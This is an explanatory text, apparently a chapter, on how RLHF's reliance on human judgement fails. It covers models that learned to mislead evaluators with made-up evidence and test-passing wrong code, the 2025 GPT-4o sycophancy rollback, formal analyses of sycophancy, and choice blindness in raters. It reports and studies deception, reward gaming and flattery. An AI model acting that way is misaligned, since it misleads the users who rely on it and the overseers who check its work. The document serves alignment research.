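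Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers and the other with a reward model fitted to judgements of arguments like these. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

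| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they weren't making less effort. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often used irrelevant evidence or contradicted themselves. After training, its arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote.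 When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

A later examination of the code casts doubt on how much of this would occur under ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could not check answers against it. During training, the language model saw only the passage's opening, which was enough to answer about one question in eight. Making its argument more persuasive was therefore almost the only way for it to earn more reward.

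Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

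Wen and colleagues replied to the criticism in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long document. Some evaluators do lack that time, but those in their own experiment had the passage and three minutes to consult it.

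The human results still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They show that a system rewarded for how its answers sound can become more convincing to people without becoming more accurate. They are weak evidence about how often this happens when both the system and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users.

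### Faults that evaluators never wanted

A reward model can also learn a preference that its evaluators don't have. A comparison records which output an evaluator preferred, but not why. If the preferred outputs usually share some irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature too.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested what happens when the model being trained is the source of this pattern. They prepared a language model whose better answers also tended to contain the unnecessary word "AI". Another language model made most of the comparisons. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without the word 79% of the time. But it also favored better answers, so its choices rewarded the word along with quality. In a check with human evaluators, the word appeared only in the preferred answer in 36% of pairs, and only in the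 rejected answer in 1%.

The fitted reward model did score answers containing the word higher. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the proportion that contained it from 20% to 60%, and reinforcement learning raised it to nearly 100%. Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ selection also increased more serious faults, such as promoting a brand or making sexist claims. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, its frequency did not increase.

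The researchers call this alignment tampering because the system influences its own training data, even if it doesn't intend to. They built the pattern in deliberately, and whether ordinary training would produce one is an open question. Existing remedies could not reduce the unwanted feature without also losing some of the improvement in quality.

Better comparisons could correct the reward model in this case, because evaluators who see two equally good answers, one with the word and one without, will choose the one without it. But this may not be enough to correct the system, which would also have to produce good answers without the word. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that penalized the word, and choosing the best of many answers still made it more common, because the system's good answers were the ones that contained it.

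The confidence bonus is harder to remove because the evaluator actually prefers confident answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to identify suspect choices and gives them less weight. In tests where three quarters of the simulated choices favoured a biased answer, this made the trained models less likely to prefer such answers. But adjusting the method required examples with known correct answers.

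The bridge example shows why some outside information is necessary. Suppose the company ignores every comparison between a confident answer and a cautious one. The bonus cancels out of the remaining comparisons, so they correctly show how she ranks the confident answers among themselves and the cautious answers among themselves. But they don't show how the two groups compare, so the company could add any number of points to every confident answer's score and fit the remaining data equally well. To choose that number, it has to check some answers against a source such as the bridge company's records.

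## The 2025 GPT-4o update: user approval as a training signal

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, after it began using user ratings in a new way to train GPT-4o, one of the models behind the service. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

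### The update and its withdrawal

ChatGPT's users can mark any reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on these ratings, along with fresher data and changes to how memory was used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

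OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, even though the scores themselves have not changed.

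OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

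### Why approval did not reveal the fault

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the thumbs ratings were now used in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to win undeserved approval would tend to pass.

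Suppose a woman who is furious with her manager asks ChatGPT whether she should resign by email that night. She may give a thumbs-up within seconds to a reply that praises her courage. If a month later she regrets resigning, the thumbs-up stays in the data with nothing linking it to her regret. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

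Waiting longer to collect ratings might not be enough, because users whom a model has convinced they are right have little reason to complain later. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that 11 AI models sided with users in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right.

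Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. These testers know OpenAI's standards for model behaviour well and spend a lot of time talking to each new model. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable user data. It launched the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

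Users helped reveal the fault after the launch. OpenAI monitored their feedback that weekend and later thanked everyone who had spoken up. A complaint about a model's general behavior can contain information that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply can't, even from the same user.

### When training increases agreement

Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The general mechanism is better understood. Sharma and colleagues had found by 2024 that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs when truthfulness and other qualities were equal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic.

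In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that she thinks it can. A reply either agrees with her or corrects her. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees before training. As with the confidence bonus, training in the ideal case weights a reply with reward $r$ by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ among agreeing replies, and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones. The probability of agreement then changes by

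$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

so training increases agreement exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. This is a special case of a result that applies to any behaviour. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it has a positive correlation with $\exp(r/\lambda)$ among the replies the model gave before.

Suppose every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply. The effect depends on how often the model agreed to begin with.

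| $\lambda$ | Agreement after training, if 20% before | Agreement after training, if 0.1% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 13% |

A model that is confident of the facts hardly ever agrees with the mistake, so training has little such agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues say this confidence effectively eliminates the problem, though in this example strong optimisation can still overcome it.

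Under weak optimisation, the direction of change depends only on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can matter more. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while one agreeing reply in ten scores 5 and the others score 0. Agreeing replies score lower on average, so weak optimisation ($\lambda = 5$) reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. Strong optimisation ($\lambda = 1$) raises it to 59%, because the rare agreeing replies that score 5 become much more common. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after light training would miss this increase.

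### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward back to the people who compare replies. For each pair of one agreeing reply $y_1$ and one correcting reply $y_0$, they take the probability $P$ that raters prefer the agreeing one, and average its log-odds:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right]$$

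If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, a reward model trained on unlimited data gives agreeing replies a higher average score exactly when $B$ is positive. If the fit is imperfect, $B$ has to exceed a margin that grows with the error.

The average reward can favour correction even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correction 60% of the time in nine out of ten cases, but in the tenth the agreeing reply is so bad that they prefer it only 1% of the time. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction.

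The bias favors whatever the user believes, so including both sides of a political debate in the data won't remove it. Raters may reward conservative replies to conservatives and progressive replies to progressives, and the reward model will learn to score agreement highly.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up comes from that person, whereas a hired evaluator usually judges replies to someone else. But a thumbs-up rates a single reply rather than comparing two, so their result about $B$ does not apply directly to the April update. Their result about optimisation holds for any reward, so it does apply, to the extent that training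 came close to the ideal case.

### Penalising agreement with a false belief

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Among all policies that agree no more often than the model did before training, they looked for the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result, using the same measure of distance as the penalty for drifting. They proved that there is only one, and that training produces it if the penalty is

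$$c = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example where agreement earns one extra point, $c$ is exactly 1, and the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time. The correction prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but doesn't remove what was already there. Calculating a separate penalty for each question would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all of them. The paper doesn't test the correction, but it cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of many replies.

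To apply the penalty, a developer has to detect agreement, which may be only implied, and training may produce agreeing replies that the detector misses. The developer must also know that the user's belief is false. This is easy for the belief about muscle and fat but much harder for the woman who wants to resign, because whether she should depends partly on what she wants from her life.

### How common the bias is

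Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer by asking whether it was sure. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The proportion was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

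These averages predicted the effect of optimisation. Choosing the best reply from a larger set made agreement with the mistake more likely where the averages favoured agreement, and less likely where they favoured correction. On the full set of questions, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

So the reward models usually scored truthful replies higher, but a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss a large minority of questions on which they did not. The size of that minority is uncertain. The instructions to support the user may have made replies warmer or more confident as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Reward models tend to give hedged replies lower scores, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for confidence. Companies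 also often use larger reward models than the ones tested.

### Overruling the users

OpenAI withdrew the update, which it would have had no reason to do if a good reply were simply one that users rate highly. It wrote that user feedback is critical to its decisions but that OpenAI is responsible for interpreting it correctly, which treats a thumbs-up as a proxy for a good reply.

The two accounts differ on what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should have measured. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promises to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is still user approval, but given later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* refers to people's welfare, which differs from satisfaction because someone can be satisfied for years with advice that is bad for them.

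The expert testers were black-box evaluators too, since they could not say exactly what was wrong. Their impressions deserved weight because they knew OpenAI's written standards and were judging the model's general manner, whereas a user rates one reply about her own concerns. But a single case can't establish how reliable such impressions are, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI still committed to blocking future launches based on this kind of evidence, even when user tests look good.

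Overruling users also risks paternalism. The woman who asks about resigning may have made up her mind months ago and want encouragement. If OpenAI discounts her thumbs-up because people like flattery, it is claiming to know better than she does what helps her. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, and promised users more control, including a choice of personalities. If she chooses an encouraging personality, that is better evidence of what she wants than a thumbs-up, because she knows what she is choosing. She can give one reply a thumbs-up without asking for flattery in every later conversation.

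### Instructions as a signal in the October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The revision treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which leaves room for cases where other evidence is clearer.

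*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage warning that a model fails people in situations they did not foresee if it "optimizes for immediate approval", and replaces their judgement with its own if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise that possibility and help her think, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will later want as a decision she has already made.

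A model may act on a user's considered judgement only within limits. Suppose a user has asked the model to stop her ordering sweets on impulse, and then asks for a chocolate cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and place the order if she does. It should not ask if she orders cupcakes for her child's class. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. The rule allows her to override her earlier instruction on impulse by answering one question, even if that instruction was the more considered one.

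Clubic also describes a business trip with a $4,000 budget limit, which the model may not exceed even if spending more would serve the user's interests. The limit is evidence of what the user wants, but it also has authority because the decision is hers. If it were only evidence, better evidence could outweigh it. Predicting her wishes well does not give the model the authority to override her limit.

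The Model Spec treats preferences about style differently from preferences about content. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users' comments and context count as evidence of how they like answers written. But the model should not adopt a political slant merely because the user seems to want one. Someone who has called herself a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless she asks for a partisan account. thezvi remarks that a model trying to get a thumbs-up above all else would slant the answer.

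CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the revision to Anthropic's constitution, a set of written principles for its Claude models. thezvi finds that the constitution emphasizes character and virtue more than the Model Spec, which relies on rules of action. Google DeepMind's standard for oversight also ranks considered judgement above a quick reaction.

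A written standard still depends on human judgement, but people can discuss it before a model has flattered them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. On the day of the October revision, it also updated the free version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce what it called excessively flattering language. Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general had sued the company two weeks earlier, alleging that it concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people using it.

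OpenAI has used GPT-5 Thinking to grade how closely another model's replies follow the Model Spec, with a scoring guide for each prompt. OpenAI checks the guides against replies that people have labelled as compliant or not. When a score based on a guide conflicts with a human label, reviewers look for a mistake in the guide, in how the grader interpreted it, and in the label.

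## Choice blindness: when people defend a preference they did not state

Psychologists have found that people will sincerely explain choices they never made. So when reviewers ask an evaluator to explain a label that looks wrong, her explanation may be poor evidence of why she chose it.

### The photograph experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected. The person then looked at the photograph and explained the choice.

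Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% if swaps they mentioned only in a later interview are included. They noticed slightly more when they had unlimited time to choose. How alike the two faces looked made no difference.

People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the swapped photograph, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness and drew no conclusion about its cause. They mentioned the radical interpretation that people may often make up their explanations of ordinary choices too.

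Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps and kept quiet. His doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), extended the effect to the taste and smell of two consumer products. People noticed no more than a third of those swaps.

Forgetting alone does not seem to explain choice blindness. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic faces looked, then showed them their ratings with some changed by three points. People missed about 41% of these changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

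### The same trick with AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to the comparisons used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset and chose the better response in each. After some comparisons, a later page showed the chosen response alone and asked the participant to justify the choice. For four of the 20 comparisons, this page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the participant's choice.

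Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. In one case, a participant had chosen a response that used Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The justification page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu sorted the justifications by which response they described, using language models as raters and then checking their classifications.

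| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| Something only in the response the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Something only in the response on the page | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

Some participants who reported no swaps during the task were still aware of them. Nine of these participants described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

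The 91% figure is not an error rate for training data, because the swap came after the participant had chosen and the recorded choice was still correct. Ordinary annotation does not swap responses, and often keeps both in view. The experiment does show that asking people to justify their recorded choices would be a poor way to find labels that had been reversed by accident. Wu cites one such accident, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. Fixing the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

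### Whether AI judges do better

Developers often use language models in place of human evaluators, so Wu tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. By late 2026, all of these were well behind the best models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for choosing the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate.

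Nine of the models accepted a false claim about their earlier choice no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The task is easier for a model than for a person, because the model's earlier answer is still in the text it receives. When Wu had the models state only their choice, without reasons, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time.

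Wu also told models correctly which response they had chosen, but said the other was much better and they should reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. This is evidence of sycophancy, though some of the responses may have been close enough in quality that changing a verdict was reasonable. A developer who replaces people with AI judges may therefore avoid choice blindness but still get judgements that depend on how someone asks.

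### What corrupted labels do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu trained two kinds of reward model on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random, then tested them on comparisons that had not been altered. For the smaller kind, accuracy fell as follows:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
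| 50% | 17.4 |

The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. Reversing about 16% of labels halved it for the smaller model, while the larger model required about 33%.

A short calculation explains the difference. If evaluators prefer A to B with probability $p$, and a fraction $s$ of labels are reversed at random, A wins in the recorded data with probability

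$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose A leads by two points, so $p$ is 88%. With 30% of labels reversed, $p'$ is 65%, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of only 0.6 points. But A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it barely changes until the fraction of reversed labels approaches one half. This is partly reassuring, because with enough data the ranking stays correct despite random errors.

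Wu then used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses, and judged the results with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selecting this way shrank as corruption rose, and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of responses, but this would happen even if the scores were random, since the highest of 64 tends to be higher than the highest of eight. Wu describes the failure as undetectable by standard accuracy, which is a fair concern at 10% corruption. At 50% corruption, however, accuracy had fallen to chance, and any developer who measured it would have noticed.

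Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Reversing the labels of the most ambiguous 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. Wu suggests that choice blindness is most common on ambiguous pairs, but the evidence for this comes from the AI judges. The human experiment doesn't estimate how many real labels are wrong, so a developer can't use it to work out which row of the table applies.

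### Three explanations

Suppose an evaluator chooses response A, then sees B on the next page and defends it. There are at least three possible explanations.

- She has a stable preference for A but reported it badly. Perhaps she skimmed the page and wrote what it seemed to ask for.
- She built a preference while answering. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and a different question or layout might have led her to choose B.
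- She has no preference between them. She chose A because she had to choose something, and could defend B just as easily.

Wu favours the second explanation, but the experiment can't establish it. The justifications that matched the original choice are weak evidence against the third explanation in those cases. A person with no preference would have had no particular reasons to remember, but she may have remembered the text. These justifications also fit both of the other explanations, because a person could remember reasons that she had only just thought of. The justifications that matched the wrong response fit all three.

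The older experiments don't rule out indifference either, even when the faces were dissimilar, because someone can find two very different faces equally attractive. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in earlier studies came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. This suggests that defending a choice can create a preference, but not that the original choice was created in the same way.

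Asking the same people again would separate the explanations better. Wu asked each question once, and lists repeat testing as future work.

| Explanation | If she gets the same question weeks later | If the question is worded differently | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference, badly reported | She mostly chooses A again | She mostly chooses A again | Use her choices and ignore her reasons |
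| Preference built while answering | She mostly chooses A again if the setting is the same | Her choice may change in a predictable way | Decide which wording and setting to trust |
| No preference | She chooses A about half the time | She still chooses A about half the time | Record a tie |

The last row is too simple, because people with no preference may follow an irrelevant cue. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. A consistent choice therefore does not prove that someone has a preference. Developers can randomise positions and let evaluators declare a tie, but some cues are in the responses themselves. The evaluator in the bridge example has no view about whether the bridge opened in 1932 or 1934, so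 they choose the response that sounds confident.

If an evaluator's choices between two responses were random, they would do little harm, because the reward model would learn to score the responses equally. If her choices depend on tone, the model will learn to reward tone. Both results are correct if her choices define which response is better, but if they are only evidence of which is better, the developer has to find out what they depend on.

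Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. If everyone had the same preferences and made random mistakes equally often, each person would have to choose wrongly about a third of the time for agreement to be this low. It seems more likely that many of the pairs were close to ties, or that people wanted different things from a response.

### Trusting suspect judgements less

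The remedy in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which gives suspect choices less weight, suits the first explanation, since it assumes that people have true preferences which biases sometimes hide. The language model that acts as judge estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced a particular choice, and the assumed rationality for that choice is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

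where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice that the judge considers 20% likely to be biased gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one that it considers 80% likely gets 0.05.

At the start of training, when the scores are equal, each choice moves them in proportion to its $\beta$. Three biased choices with a $\beta$ of 0.05 count for about 0.15 in total, while one unbiased choice counts for 0.95. The method can therefore learn the unbiased answer even when biased choices outnumber unbiased ones by three to one.

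The paper tested it at that ratio, using simulated choices on questions that tend to elicit known biases. In the best-known example, people who read about Linda, a former student activist, often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. On the larger of two datasets, a language model trained with the adjusted $\beta$ answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and under 2% after training with a fixed $\beta$. Its performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

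The results depended heavily on how often the judge recognised the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Every pair contained one correct answer and one biased answer, so a judge that could recognise the biased answer could have chosen the correct one itself. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the judge's ability to recognise biases and not from a better reading of the human choices.

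The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say risks paternalism. It responds that the method reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, because probability theory settles the answer. It is less convincing for another bias in the tests, the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something only because of what they have already put into it. A judge might attribute Ruth's decision to keep the orchard to that fallacy, when she believes she is keeping a promise.

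If the evaluator formed her preference while answering, or never had one, the method has no true preference to recover. Giving her choice less weight still makes sense if she made it because of an irrelevant cue, but the developer must then get the correct answer from somewhere else.

### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. Participants learned the rules of a driving game in which each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. They then compared short clips of a vehicle driving.

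An algorithm could assume that people compare clips by partial return, the points earned within the clip, or by regret, the amount by which the decisions in the clip fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In the first clip it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. In the second it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a partial return of −3. The first clip is better by partial return. But if the vehicle then drives straight to the goal, it finishes with 36 points after the first clip and 40 after the second. If 40 is the best possible total, the first clip has a regret of 4 and the second has none, so the second clip is better by regret.

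The researchers tried three ways of influencing people:

- **Showing the numbers.** Between 39 and 43 people in each group compared clips with the partial return, the regret or no figure displayed. Both figures shifted choices towards the matching model. This works only when the developer already knows the true rewards, so it mainly tested whether people could be influenced.
- **Training.** Groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two measures, and their choices moved strongly towards it. When other groups had to apply their training to a new game, the effect lasted for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.
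- **Changing the question.** Groups of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. The third produced no significant shift towards regret.

In a version of the game with random events, asking people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved them towards a model the researchers had not been aiming for. The effect of a new wording is therefore hard to predict.

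Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express preferences without changing the underlying rewards. This is reasonable in the game, because the researchers had taught everyone the same rewards and could compare those with the rewards the algorithm learned. Most of the interventions helped the algorithm learn better rewards. But when people were trained to use partial return in the original game, their choices fitted the model more closely, and the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from untrained people's choices. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that a measurement has improved.

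Outside the game, nobody gives the evaluator a list of rewards. If she has a stable preference, a clearer question may help her report it. If she builds her preference while answering, a question about immediate outcomes may lead her to care more about them, and the developer will have changed the preference being measured. If she has no preference, the training gives her a rule for choosing, and her consistent answers will reflect that rule.

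Evaluators also adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a particular norm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that human feedback is better understood as the result of a survey than as a direct observation of stable preferences.

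### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues argue that AI developers have paid too little attention to the psychology of these judgements. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), names five bottlenecks, which earlier examples can illustrate:

- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement:** an evaluator overrates confident answers, or answers differently when the wording changes.
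- **Plural and contested values:** people disagree about what makes a response good, and a single score tends to follow the majority.
- **Limited attention and throughput:** people get tired, and can review only a small part of what AI systems produce.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning:** someone who resigned on ChatGPT's advice may find it hard to judge what would have happened if she had stayed.
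- **Expertise-limited verification:** an evaluator without the records can't tell which date for the bridge is right.

The paper calls for research on amplifying human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more work and exceed people's expertise. AISI's research agenda suggests experiments in which researchers give more weight to more confident raters, pool several raters' answers, let raters discuss a case first, or give them more time. Researchers could also let raters question the AI system, or test whether raters ignore AI assistants or follow them too readily.

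The choice blindness experiments give some reason for caution about two of these ideas. People were as confident about choices they had never made as about their real ones, so confidence may not identify unreliable explanations. Extra time helped people notice swaps, but they still missed most of them. According to the agenda, slower judgements also mean less training data, and both very easy and very hard choices may be best made quickly.

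Such experiments are easiest to interpret when the right answer is known, and the agenda assumes that an output's quality is knowable in principle. Several of the same researchers describe the target differently in a 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues). They describe human values as hidden, dependent on context and changing over time, and ask what feedback measures. If raters agree more after discussing the date of a bridge, researchers can look up the date to see whether the discussion helped. They have no such check when raters discuss whether Ruth may sell the orchard, because greater agreement may mean that the raters corrected a mistake or that the most persuasive person changed the others' minds.

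## Evaluators with incomplete or false beliefs

An evaluator may know what she wants and still approve of the wrong thing because she is mistaken about what the system did. Asking her again or giving her longer to think won't help if she never learns the missing fact. When a robot hand only appeared to hold an object, OpenAI could deal with the problem by adding lines to the scene. Such mistakes are harder to correct when the system acts in ways that no person can follow.

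### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. The AI controls a building full of sensors and machinery, and many of its plans are too complicated for a person to understand. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera in the vault would show if the AI carried out a given plan. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI chooses a plan whose video the model predicts will get a high rating.

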